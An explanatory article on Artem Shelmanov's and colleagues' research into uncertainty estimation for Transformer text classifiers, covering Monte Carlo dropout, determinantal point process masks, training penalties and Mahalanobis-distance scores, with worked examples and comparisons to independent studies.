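# Artem Shelmanov's early work on uncertainty estimation for Transformer text classifiers

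## The problem of knowing when a text classifier is wrong

Artem Shelmanov is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text. Between 2021 and 2023, he and his co-authors studied uncertainty estimation for text classifiers, which gives each prediction a score that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong. They wanted scores that identify a classifier's mistakes with little enough computation for practical use, and for text classification they largely succeeded. A classifier's own output probabilities already identify mistakes fairly well. Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues (2021), in *How Certain is Your Transformer?*, improved on them by running each text through the network twenty times with random neurons switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), which took about twenty times as long. A year later, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin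 and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, roughly matched or beat that method on text classification by using a distance computed inside the network, which added almost no computation.

Shelmanov was a postdoctoral researcher at Skoltech, a technical university in Moscow, from 2019 to 2021. He then headed a research group at AIRI, a non-profit AI institute, until the end of 2022, and then moved to MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. These dates come from MBZUAI's notice for a talk he gave, *Safety of Deploying NLP Models* (2024). The papers are joint work, and Artem Vazhentsev, a student Shelmanov co-supervised, is the first author of those from 2022 and 2023.

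### How a Transformer classifies text

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The classifiers in these papers start out as pre-trained Transformers. A Transformer is a neural network that turns each word into a long list of numbers, then revises those numbers layer by layer based on the surrounding words. Pre-training uses large amounts of ordinary text and comes before anyone has picked a task. During pre-training, BERT learns by filling in hidden words, while ELECTRA, a later model with the same architecture, learns by spotting words that a second network has replaced with plausible substitutes.

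Fine-tuning turns this general model into a classifier. Developers add a small output layer that converts the network's representation of a text into one number per class, then train the whole network on labelled examples. The labelled set can be small. MRPC, a standard collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the two sentences mean the same thing, has only about 3,700 training pairs. Shelmanov and colleagues fine-tuned a version of ELECTRA with 110 million parameters, going through their training data four times. Less than 1% of those parameters are in the last layer, so nearly all the computing happens in the "body" underneath it.

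The numbers that come out of the last layer can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each number and divides by the total:

p(class c) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_c is the output for class c and K is the number of classes. If the network outputs 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" on a review, softmax gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The classifier answers "positive", and the simplest uncertainty score, softmax response, is one minus the highest probability, or 0.12. Doubling the outputs to 4 and 0 leaves the answer unchanged but raises its probability to 0.98 and lowers the uncertainty to 0.02. Scaling all the outputs by the same positive factor can therefore change the reported confidence a great deal without changing the predicted label.

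Training tends to push those outputs too far apart. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain why in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The training loss falls as the network gives the correct label a higher probability, even after the network gets nearly every training example right. From then on, the network can lower the loss only by becoming more confident, and large networks have plenty of capacity to do so. In one of their runs on images, the error on new data fell from 29% to 27% while the network became overconfident and the quality of its probabilities got worse. A later study of image classifiers, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), found that most models are only slightly overconfident on data similar to their training data, and tend to become more overconfident as the data becomes less similar.

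Softmax response can be fairly good at ranking answers by how likely they are to be right, even when its probabilities are poor estimates. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a simple classifier on film reviews. The average top probability on the reviews it got wrong was 74%, which is far too high for answers that were all incorrect. Even so, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a lower probability than a randomly chosen right one 82% of the time.

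### Detecting errors, and two problems that resemble it

Misclassification detection uses an uncertainty score to separate a classifier's wrong answers from its right ones. The score only needs to rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong. To test a score, researchers run the classifier on texts with known labels, mark each answer as right or wrong, and check how well the score predicts those marks. The test works the same way whether the original labels describe sentiment, grammar or paraphrase.

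Calibration is a different goal from finding errors. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are right. A classifier that gives every text a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for finding errors because they are all the same. Conversely, if a classifier's confidence is 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.98 whenever it is wrong, it is badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values would catch every mistake.

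*The Art of Abstention* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction using temperature scaling, the most common fix for overconfidence, which divides all the outputs by one constant before the softmax. This lowers confidence on every example but, the paper notes, doesn't change how the examples rank by confidence. Strictly, this holds for two classes, and with three or more some examples can change places. A two-class classifier could therefore go from badly calibrated to well calibrated without getting any better at flagging its own errors.

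Large networks can be overconfident and still tend to be less certain of their wrong answers than of their right ones. Xin and colleagues compared BERT with an LSTM, an older and smaller kind of network, on a task of matching questions with sentences that answer them. BERT was right 91.6% of the time and the LSTM 62.7%. Their figures imply that a wrong answer looked more uncertain than a right one roughly 85% of the time for BERT and 62% for the LSTM.

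The other related problem is out-of-distribution detection, or spotting inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Splitting uncertainty into two kinds helps show how this problem differs.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. For example, a sentiment classifier trained only on film reviews would not have learned that "It really sucks" can be praise in a review of a vacuum cleaner. Relevant training examples would reduce this uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more examples do not remove it. For example, a classifier might have to decide whether the comment "you absolute idiot, I love you" is toxic. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, point out that people annotate toxicity according to definitions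 that can conflict. If half of the annotators would call the comment toxic, the classifier's prediction will often differ from the label in the data set, no matter how long the classifier trains.

An out-of-distribution detector only has to capture epistemic uncertainty. It should flag the vacuum cleaner review but not the comment, since there is nothing unusual about the comment. A misclassification detector has to flag the comment, and it should flag the vacuum cleaner review only if the classifier gets it wrong. The 2022 paper calls misclassification detection the more challenging task because a method has to capture both kinds of uncertainty.

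Xin and colleagues describe abstention as a response to the model's uncertainty, and they distinguish this from questions that even people cannot answer. Their example is the sentence "I enjoyed movies before watching this", which people easily read as a complaint although its vocabulary is cheerful. Many errors fit this description. But when researchers score a detector, an ambiguous text with a debatable label counts as an error like any other, so a detector that ignores ambiguity will score lower.

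Error detection doesn't always score lower than detecting unfamiliar texts, however. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the top softmax probability for both tasks. With the film-review classifier, it separated product reviews from film reviews 95% of the time and wrong answers from right ones 82% of the time, which fits the claim that error detection is harder. With a classifier of newsgroup posts, the order flipped, and the scores were 75% for posts on subjects missing from the training data and 89% for errors. Unfamiliar texts that closely resemble familiar ones are also hard to detect.

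### Measuring how good a score is

The percentages in the last few paragraphs are all values of ROC AUC, the main measure in the 2021 paper. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. It is 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for a perfect one, though papers often multiply these values by 100.

Suppose a classifier makes five predictions that, ordered from least to most uncertain, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Pairing each wrong prediction with each right one gives six pairs, and a pair is correctly ordered if the wrong prediction is the more uncertain of the two. The wrong prediction in fifth place is more uncertain than all three right ones, and the wrong prediction in third place is more uncertain than two of the three. Five of the six pairs are correctly ordered, so ROC AUC is 5/6, or about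 0.83.

RCC-AUC, the main measure in the 2022 paper, comes from selective classification. In that setting the classifier may abstain on its most uncertain inputs, which the system then rejects or sends to a person. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and risk is the share of errors among the accepted ones. The risk-coverage curve plots one against the other. For the same five predictions, start by accepting only the least uncertain one and then let in the others one at a time:

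| Predictions accepted | Newest one | Errors accepted | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | right | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | wrong | 2 | 0.40 |

RCC-AUC is the area under this curve, and lower is better. LM-Polygraph, a software library from Shelmanov's team, averages the risks by default (*Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.risk_cov_curve*), which gives 0.20 here. If both errors were in the last two places, the result would be 0.13. No ordering can bring it to zero, because the classifier makes two mistakes in five predictions.

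The values that Vazhentsev and colleagues report are much larger and look like sums rather than averages. Softmax response gets 22.3 on MRPC, whose test set has about 400 pairs, so the average risk would be around 5.5%. Because a larger test set produces a larger sum, these figures can be used to compare methods on one data set but not results across data sets.

ROC AUC measures only how well a classifier's errors are ranked, not how many there are. If retraining corrected the wrong answer in fifth place in the five-prediction example without changing the order, the classifier would make one mistake instead of two, but ROC AUC would fall from 0.83 to 0.5. This is because the uncertainty score had ranked the corrected error well, and only two of the four remaining wrong-right pairs are in the correct order. RCC-AUC would improve from 0.20 to 0.16, since it reflects both the number of errors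 and their order.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) make this objection to ROC AUC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, but they also argue that RCC-AUC puts too much weight on confident errors. In the toy case, moving an error from fifth place to fourth adds 0.25 to the summed risk, while moving one from second place to first adds 1. ROC AUC would count each move as one swapped pair. Their alternative divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all predictions instead of the number accepted, and it substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of the six data sets they tried. One could reply that confident errors deserve extra weight because nobody will check them. Still, a small lead in RCC-AUC may partly reflect the choice of measure. RCC-AUC remains standard, and Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) describe it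 as the foremost measure for selective classification in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*.

### Choosing which texts to label

Uncertainty scores are also useful while a classifier is still being trained. In active learning, a partly trained model picks the texts that people should label next, usually the ones it is most uncertain about, to make better use of a limited labelling budget. Shelmanov, Dmitri Puzyrev and eight co-authors studied this for sequence tagging, in which a model labels each word of a text, for instance as part of a person's name. Their companion paper, *Active Learning for Sequence Tagging with Deep Pre-trained Models and Bayesian Uncertainty*, appeared in 2021.

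Labelling for such tasks is slow, and combining pre-trained models with active learning can considerably reduce the amount needed. Shelmanov, Puzyrev and colleagues tested this combination with a range of uncertainty scores, including several versions of Monte Carlo dropout. They also showed that a distilled model, a smaller network trained to imitate a full-size Transformer, can choose which texts to label in place of the larger model, which takes less computing.

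## Monte Carlo dropout and the 2021 experiments

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which that active-learning study also used, is the main method in *How Certain is Your Transformer?* Dropout is a training technique that sets the outputs of a random share of the neurons in certain layers, often 10%, to zero at each training step. This keeps the network from relying too much on any one neuron, which makes it less likely to memorise its training examples. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, so the same text always gets the same probabilities. MC dropout leaves it on and uses the resulting variation in the probabilities to estimate uncertainty.

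### From random masks to averaged probabilities

The procedure for one text has four steps:

1. Draw a random dropout mask, the choice of which neurons are off, for every dropout layer. The body of the ELECTRA model in the 2021 paper has 37 such layers.
2. Run the text through the network with those masks and record the class probabilities.
3. Repeat both steps with new masks until there are T sets of probabilities. The 2021 paper used T = 20.
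4. Average the T probabilities for each class, and compute an uncertainty score from the average, from the spread, or from both.

Every pass uses a slightly different network, so the procedure resembles running T different classifiers. A deep ensemble runs several separately trained copies of the classifier, but developers have to train and store every copy, while MC dropout needs only one trained network.

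Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave a theoretical reason to treat the variation between passes as uncertainty. Ordinary training finds one setting of the network's parameters, but many others would fit the training data about as well and could give very different answers on texts unlike the training examples. A Bayesian approach assigns each setting a probability, based on the data and prior assumptions, and averages the predictions of all the settings. Nobody can calculate that average exactly for a network with millions of parameters.

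Gal and Ghahramani replaced the exact distribution over settings with a simpler one, in which the parameters keep their trained values except for random groups set to zero, as happens when neurons are switched off. They showed that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large parameters, brings this simpler distribution as close as it can get to the Bayesian one for a type of model called a deep Gaussian process. Each pass with new masks then uses a random draw from the simpler distribution, and averaging the passes approximates the Bayesian average.

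Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the benefit of Monte Carlo dropout with a two-class problem and an input far from the training data. The best-fitting function gives a large output there, which softmax turns into a probability of 1. Other plausible functions give much lower outputs there, so averaging the probabilities produces a less confident answer. The method works on any network that already has dropout, without retraining. They suggested that a system could pass uncertain inputs to a person, for instance in a post office that sorts letters by zip code.

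The theory fits Transformers only loosely, because the proof assumes dropout before every layer of parameters and standard Transformers apply it in other places. Sankararaman, Wang and Fang (2022) worked out in *BayesFormer* where the dropout masks would have to go. Their version applies dropout to the input before the network converts it into its internal representation, and rearranges the masks inside attention, the part of a Transformer that combines information from different words. ELECTRA and BERT don't do this, so the Bayesian derivation doesn't guarantee that MC dropout will work well on them. It could still work well as a low-compute ensemble, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

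### Three ways to score the passes

Shelmanov and colleagues compared three scores. Write p_t(c) for the probability of class c in pass t, and p̄(c) for its average over all T passes:

Sampled maximum probability = 1 − max_c p̄(c)

Probability variance = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_c (p_t(c) − p̄(c))²

BALD = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t)

Sampled maximum probability is softmax response applied to the averaged probabilities. Probability variance measures how far the individual passes fall from their average. BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual passes. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c), measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. With two classes, it is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 0.69 when each has half.

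Three examples with two passes and two classes show how the scores differ:

| Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Sampled maximum probability | Probability variance | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

In the last two rows the average is (0.5, 0.5), so sampled maximum probability is 0.5 and the entropy of the average is 0.69 in both. When both passes are (0.5, 0.5), each has an entropy of 0.69, and BALD is 0. When the passes are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each has an entropy of 0.33, and BALD is 0.37. BALD therefore measures disagreement between passes, and it is 0 for a text on which every pass gives (0.5, 0.5) as well as for one on which every pass gives the same confident prediction.

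This made sense originally because Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, wanted to find the examples whose labels would reveal the most about a model's parameters. They looked for inputs on which the model's overall prediction is uncertain but each setting of the parameters gives a confident prediction. A label for such an input rules out some of the settings, while a label for an inherently ambiguous input is close to random and reveals little about which setting is right.

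BALD is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, as described in the previous section. *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022) describes the first term of the formula as total uncertainty and the second as aleatoric uncertainty, so the difference is epistemic uncertainty. A misclassification detector also has to catch errors on ambiguous texts, so one might expect BALD to do worse at that task than sampled maximum probability.

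### What the 2021 paper found

Shelmanov and colleagues tested the scores on three tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests: MRPC, the paraphrase task; SST-2, classifying sentences as positive or negative; and CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical. They used only a random 2% of SST-2 to imitate a project with little training data. The models were ELECTRA and DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT with 66 million parameters, built for speed.

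The authors trained each model three times per task with different random seeds, and repeated the random passes with five more seeds for each trained model. During these passes they switched off 10% of neurons, the rate that worked best in preliminary tests. Higher rates worsened error detection because the classifier deteriorated. The baseline was softmax response from one ordinary pass.

The table gives the results for ELECTRA. The first row shows ROC AUC multiplied by 100, and the other rows show the change in points from that baseline.

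| Dropout during prediction | Score | SST-2 | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Softmax response | 79.7 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| All layers | Sampled maximum probability | +3.2 | +5.5 | +3.2 |
| All layers | Probability variance | +4.7 | +7.2 | +2.9 |
| All layers | BALD | +5.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Last layer only | Sampled maximum probability | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Last layer only | Probability variance | −1.9 | −3.0 | −1.4 |
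| Last layer only | BALD | −5.0 | −5.6 | −3.9 |

With dropout on in every layer, all three scores beat the softmax response baseline on all three tasks. When one wrong and one right prediction are paired on MRPC, softmax response ranks about 21% of the pairs in the wrong order, while BALD misranks about 14%, a third fewer. BALD reduces these ranking mistakes by about a quarter on SST-2 and about an eighth on CoLA.

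The gain varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points for BALD on MRPC, 2.4 on SST-2 and 0.4 on CoLA. Each figure comes from three trained networks, and the classifier gets few of MRPC's evaluation pairs wrong, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

BALD did better than sampled maximum probability on two of the three tasks, even though it was designed to ignore ambiguity. The shape of the softmax function probably explains this. Suppose that different dropout masks move the gap between a classifier's two outputs up or down by 1. If the average gap is 0, the first class gets probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, and BALD is 0.11. If the average gap is 4, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.99, and BALD is only 0.009. Masks that disturb every text equally therefore produce much more disagreement on texts near the boundary between two classes, so in a real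 network BALD can be high for ambiguous texts as well as unfamiliar ones.

Using dropout only in the last layer failed. The earlier layers then produce the same representation of the text on every pass, and the masks affect only the final step. Averaging the passes nearly reproduces the ordinary probabilities, so sampled maximum probability barely changes. Variance and BALD discard most of the information in the average and depend on the spread between passes, which here predicted errors less well than the original probability. The experiments also included more diverse masks for the last layer, whose results mostly fell between those of the two versions in the table.

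DistilBERT showed the same pattern with smaller gains. Its baselines were 76.6, 76.6 and 73.0, and BALD with dropout in all layers added 2.3, 2.4 and 1.1 points. The gains may be smaller partly because DistilBERT has half as many Transformer layers as BERT, and so fewer places to apply dropout.

The improvement required much more computing time. ELECTRA processed the SST-2 evaluation set in 3.07 seconds with one ordinary pass and 65.5 seconds with 20 passes through the whole network. For MRPC, the times were 1.43 and 30.2 seconds. Using dropout only in the last layer took 3.17 seconds on SST-2, because the software can run the rest of the network once and repeat only that layer. Gal and Ghahramani pointed out that the passes can run at the same time, so users needn't wait longer if there is enough hardware. But the total computation is still about 20 times as large, which Shelmanov and colleagues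 considered a serious obstacle to practical use.

### Independent tests

The closest independent check, Gu and Hopkins's *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing* (2023), supports the main result. They compared several ways of scoring confidence on six GLUE tasks, including the three from the 2021 paper. They fine-tuned BERT ten times per task and used 30 dropout passes, having found that 50 were hardly better. Their measure, refinement, takes every pair of one wrong and one right prediction and gives the share in which the right one has the higher confidence score. It equals ROC AUC except in how it treats ties.

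Two versions of MC dropout, one using the average probability and the other the variance, each beat the highest softmax probability in roughly three-quarters of the 60 trials (95% confidence interval 62% to 85%). Gu and Hopkins credited only MC dropout with a significant improvement. The other techniques included a score based on distances to training examples and two special training methods, one of them from Xin and colleagues.

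The interval is calculated as if all 60 trials were independent, but ten trials on the same task share data, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The win rate also doesn't show how large the wins are. Both the uncertainty and the size of the wins matter in deciding whether 30 passes are worth the extra computation.

*Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) tested BERT on 17 data sets and measured the area under the risk-coverage curve. On natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, MC dropout improved the area by an average of only 0.28 on data like the training data. It did best on duplicate detection, the kind of task to which MRPC belongs, and the 2021 paper also found its largest gain on MRPC. The benefit of MC dropout thus seems to depend heavily on the task.

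MC dropout did worse than softmax on adversarial data, which is designed to fool classifiers. For duplicate detection, it worsened the area by 1.76. Varshney and colleagues attribute this to the low accuracy of the individual passes. If most passes misclassify a text, combining them can produce a confident wrong answer.

Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, found that softmax and MC dropout performed about equally on five data sets, while MC dropout took at least ten times as long. This result mostly agrees with the 2021 paper, though it appears to contradict it, because Holm and colleagues used dropout only in the final dropout layer to save computation. Shelmanov and colleagues had also found no improvement with that version.

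In a test on newsgroup posts, Holm and colleagues removed the 20% of posts with the highest uncertainty and measured macro F1, a score that gives every class equal weight. It rose from 0.86 to 0.95 with softmax and to 0.92 with averaged dropout passes. They acknowledge that dropout throughout the network may do better. When they added random noise to the representations of the posts, softmax became far more overconfident than their lower-compute version of MC dropout, but that result concerns calibration and doesn't show which method ranks errors better.

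Ulmer and colleagues' results are less favourable to MC dropout. They compared eight kinds of model on English voice commands, Danish named entities and Finnish parts of speech, and checked whether uncertainty rose with the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if ranking predictions by uncertainty and by loss gives the same order, and −1 if it gives opposite orders. On individual Finnish words, BERT with MC dropout scored 0.14. Another BERT model, which needs only one pass and models the distribution of its internal representations, scored 0.39. Both labelled 87% of the words correctly, so a difference in accuracy doesn't explain the gap. The gap was smaller on Danish, where they scored 0.42 and 0.56 respectively.

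In Ulmer and colleagues' results, the word-level scores that followed the loss best came from the output probabilities. In the Finnish sentence they examined closely, the passes disagreed little, and most of the total uncertainty appeared to be aleatoric. On SST-2 and MRPC, by contrast, BALD had the lead. But labelling words is a different task from classifying whole texts, and Ulmer and colleagues reported the best of several scores for each model. Their results do not directly compare MC dropout with softmax response on the same network.

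Dropout during prediction can also make the classifier less accurate. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 Transformers on 800 examples and tested them on 200. In half the examples, the models had to judge whether an answer to a factual question was correct, and in the other half, whether a continuation of an everyday scene was the right one. With the usual 10% dropout left on, 10 of the 19 models lost accuracy. ELECTRA fell from 73.5% to 67.3%, and a RoBERTa model already trained on question answering fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, about the level of guessing.

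Caiado and Hahsler conclude that MC dropout is unsuitable for estimating uncertainty in the affected models, but their experiment doesn't establish this. They ran 100 passes, computed the accuracy of each one separately, and then averaged the accuracies. MC dropout instead averages the probabilities before choosing an answer, which can cancel out mistakes that occur in only some passes. They also never tested whether wrong answers had higher uncertainty scores than right ones, which is what the 2021 paper measured. Average accuracy across all 19 models also fell by only about 1.4 points.

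A developer can also avoid the loss of accuracy by doing what Gu and Hopkins did, which was to take each answer from an ordinary pass with dropout off and use the random passes only to decide how far to trust it. The uncertainty score can still be less reliable if the random passes are poor, as happened on the adversarial data.

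## Cheaper scores from diverse masks and internal distances

Most of the computation in MC dropout comes from running the whole Transformer on every pass. Restricting dropout to the last layer avoids this, but with ordinary random masks it did no better than softmax response in 2021. Shelmanov and his co-authors therefore tried two alternatives. One chose the masks more carefully, and the other replaced repeated passes with a distance computed from a single pass.

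### Masks that favour dissimilar neurons

The masks come from *Dropout Strikes Back* (2020) by Tsymbalov, Fedyanin and Panov, who all later co-wrote the 2021 paper. They noticed that many neurons in a layer are highly correlated. If two neurons rise and fall together, switching one off changes little, because the other still carries nearly the same signal. Random masks can therefore give predictions that are too similar to be informative.

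A determinantal point process (DPP) is a random way of choosing a subset that favours items unlike one another. Tsymbalov and colleagues measured the correlation between the outputs of every pair of neurons in a layer and put these numbers in a matrix C. The DPP then keeps exactly the set S of neurons switched on with probability

P(S) = det(C_S) / det(C + I)

Here C_S contains only the rows and columns of C for neurons in S, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The determinant of C_S, written det(C_S), is 1 if the neurons in S are uncorrelated and 0 if one of them duplicates another.

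For a layer of two neurons with correlation r, the probability of keeping both is (1 − r²)/(4 − r²). This is about 0.06 (0.19/3.19) at a correlation of 0.9 and about 0.25 (0.99/3.99) at 0.1. Ordinary dropout at a rate of 10% would keep both neurons with probability 0.81, whatever their correlation.

Even with almost no correlation, the DPP switches off far more neurons than ordinary dropout does. *Optimized Algorithms to Sample Determinantal Point Processes* (Tremblay, Barthelmé and Amblard, 2018) gives the average size of the chosen set as the sum of λ/(1 + λ) over the eigenvalues λ of the matrix. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix for N neurons add up to N. Since λ/(1 + λ) grows more slowly as λ increases, the sum is largest when every eigenvalue is 1, which means that no neurons are correlated. The sum is then N/2, so a DPP with this matrix keeps at most half the neurons on average.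 With two neurons and a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and the DPP keeps only 0.75 neurons on average.

A network trained with 10% dropout has rarely run with so few neurons active. Tsymbalov and colleagues compensated by dividing each neuron's output by its probability of staying on, which leaves the average input to the next layer unchanged. Shelmanov and colleagues instead made each final mask by averaging several DPP masks, so a neuron is fully off only if all of them leave it out. But averaging more masks makes the final masks more alike, which reduces the diversity the DPP was meant to provide.

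In the 2020 paper, DPP masks gave better uncertainty scores than ordinary random masks on three image datasets. But the networks tested had dropout only before the last layer, so the comparison was with the version of MC dropout that later failed on Transformers. It didn't show that DPP masks could match dropout throughout a network.

The 2021 paper made that comparison. The table shows what DPP masks in ELECTRA's last layer added to the ROC AUC of softmax response, in points:

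| Score | SST-2 | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled maximum probability | +3.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Probability variance | +2.7 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| BALD | +0.7 | +2.1 | −2.0 |

The method's best gains were 3.2 points on SST-2 and 2.1 on MRPC, compared with 5.2 and 7.5 for dropout in all layers. There was no improvement on CoLA, and no gain with DistilBERT was larger than 0.6 points. But the method was fast, taking 3.33 seconds with ELECTRA on the SST-2 evaluation set, compared with 3.07 for one ordinary pass.

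These gains are uncertain. Their standard deviations were 2.4 points on SST-2 and 3.1 on MRPC. The best score on one task was also the worst or second worst on another, so a developer wouldn't know in advance which to use. Shelmanov and colleagues set the density of the masks separately for each task. They averaged enough masks to keep at least 30% of ELECTRA's neurons on for SST-2, but used settings equivalent to 80% for MRPC and 60% for CoLA. They don't explain how they chose these values, and if they used the evaluation results, the gains would be overstated.

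### A second selection step and two training penalties

Vazhentsev and colleagues returned to the method in 2022 in a larger comparison. They used ELECTRA and a second pre-trained Transformer, DeBERTa, which has 138 million parameters. Their classification tasks were again MRPC, CoLA and SST-2, this time with 10% of the SST-2 training data. They added CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for named entity recognition, a sequence-tagging task that involves finding names in text. They ran each experiment with six random seeds. They chose the settings for their own methods on held-out data, so the doubt about the 2021 densities does not apply here.

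Their new version, diverse DPP (DDPP), first draws a pool of 100 masks with a DPP and then selects a varied set from it, usually 50. They tried two ways of selecting:

- **By neurons:** a second DPP treats whole masks as the items and favours masks that keep different neurons on.
- **By predictions:** the system picks the masks whose predictions vary most on 5,000 film reviews from outside the training data.

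To handle the shortage of active neurons, they recalibrated each mask with its own temperature-scaling constant instead of averaging masks.

DDPP alone gave little improvement over softmax response. On MRPC, its RCC-AUC (lower is better) was between 21.8 and 23.9 depending on the version, against 22.3 for softmax response. Selecting by neurons helped slightly on the other two tasks. With probability variance as the score, it lowered the original DPP masks' RCC-AUC from 18.6 to 16.7 on SST-2 and from 53.5 to 49.8 on CoLA. Softmax response got 17.9 and 49.5 on these tasks. These differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

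DDPP looked much better in combination with a penalty during training. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested two penalties, each of which adds a term to the training loss. The confident-error penalty comes from Xin and colleagues. It looks at pairs of training examples in which the classifier gets one wrong and the other right:

penalty for a pair = max(0, confidence on the wrong answer − confidence on the right answer)²

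The penalty is 0.04 if the classifier has a confidence of 0.9 in a wrong answer and 0.7 in a right one, and zero if the confidences are swapped. It directly trains the network to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which is what misclassification detection requires.

The metric penalty comes from *Mitigating Uncertainty in Document Classification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). It pulls the network's internal representations of texts in the same class together and pushes those of texts in different classes apart until they are at least a set distance from each other. A small disturbance from dropout is then less likely to move a text across the boundary between classes. In the paper's tests on newsgroup posts with an older kind of network, the penalty improved both the classifier and the dropout scores.

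With the confident-error penalty, the best version of DDPP reached an RCC-AUC of 14.3 on MRPC. But softmax response with the same penalty reached 14.6 without masks, so almost all of the improvement from 22.3 came from the penalty. On CoLA, the penalty made softmax response worse, raising its RCC-AUC from 49.5 to 57.0, while the metric penalty lowered it to 44.5. A developer would have to test which penalty suits a task, and both require retraining the classifier.

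The improvement on MRPC is also large partly because the baseline was unstable. The standard deviation of softmax response across seeds was 8.1 without a penalty and 1.6 with the confident-error penalty. In Xin and colleagues' own test on MRPC, the penalty lowered BERT's RCC-AUC only from 33.8 to 31.2. A few bad runs may therefore have made the 2022 baseline look worse than softmax response usually is.

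### Distance from the training data

An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far a text's representation lies from the boundary between classes. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* that this distance differs from the representation's distance to the training data. An unfamiliar text can therefore get a confident prediction if it lies far from the boundary, as in Gal and Ghahramani's two-class example.

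Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text is from the training data directly. Kimin Lee and co-authors had proposed it as an uncertainty score for image classifiers in 2018, and others had since used it with Transformers to detect unfamiliar texts. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested whether it could also find errors on ordinary test data. The score is

u(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where h is the internal representation of text x, μ_c is the centre of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the training texts spread in each direction. Computing it takes three steps:

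1. After fine-tuning, run the training texts through the network and record their representations.
2. Average the representations in each class to get its centre, and calculate the covariance matrix.
3. For a new text, make one ordinary pass, compute the distance to every class centre and take the smallest.

Scaling by the covariance matters because the same distance can be normal in one direction and unusual in another. Suppose the training texts have a variance of 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another. A text 2 units from the centre along the first axis scores 2²/4 = 1, while a text 2 units away along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16.

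The method can work only if distances inside the network say something about differences between texts. A network might map two very different texts to nearly the same point, or two similar ones to distant points. Liu and colleagues express the requirement as a pair of bounds, called the bi-Lipschitz condition:

L₁ × d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ × d(x₁, x₂)

Here d is a meaningful distance between the inputs, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound stops the network from merging inputs that differ in meaning, and the upper bound stops it from exaggerating trivial differences.

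Liu and colleagues enforce these bounds with spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. This works in residual networks, whose blocks add a correction to their input. If the corrections for two inputs can differ by at most half the distance between the inputs, inputs 1 unit apart end up between 0.5 and 1.5 units apart.

Vazhentsev and colleagues applied spectral normalisation to only one matrix, in the linear layer of the classification head, which is the small part added on top of the Transformer body. At each training step, they estimated the largest factor by which the matrix could stretch a vector and divided the matrix by it. They then computed Mahalanobis distances from the layer's output. Dividing the matrix only after training would leave the score unchanged, because the representations and their spread would shrink together. Any benefit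 must therefore come from how the normalisation changes training.

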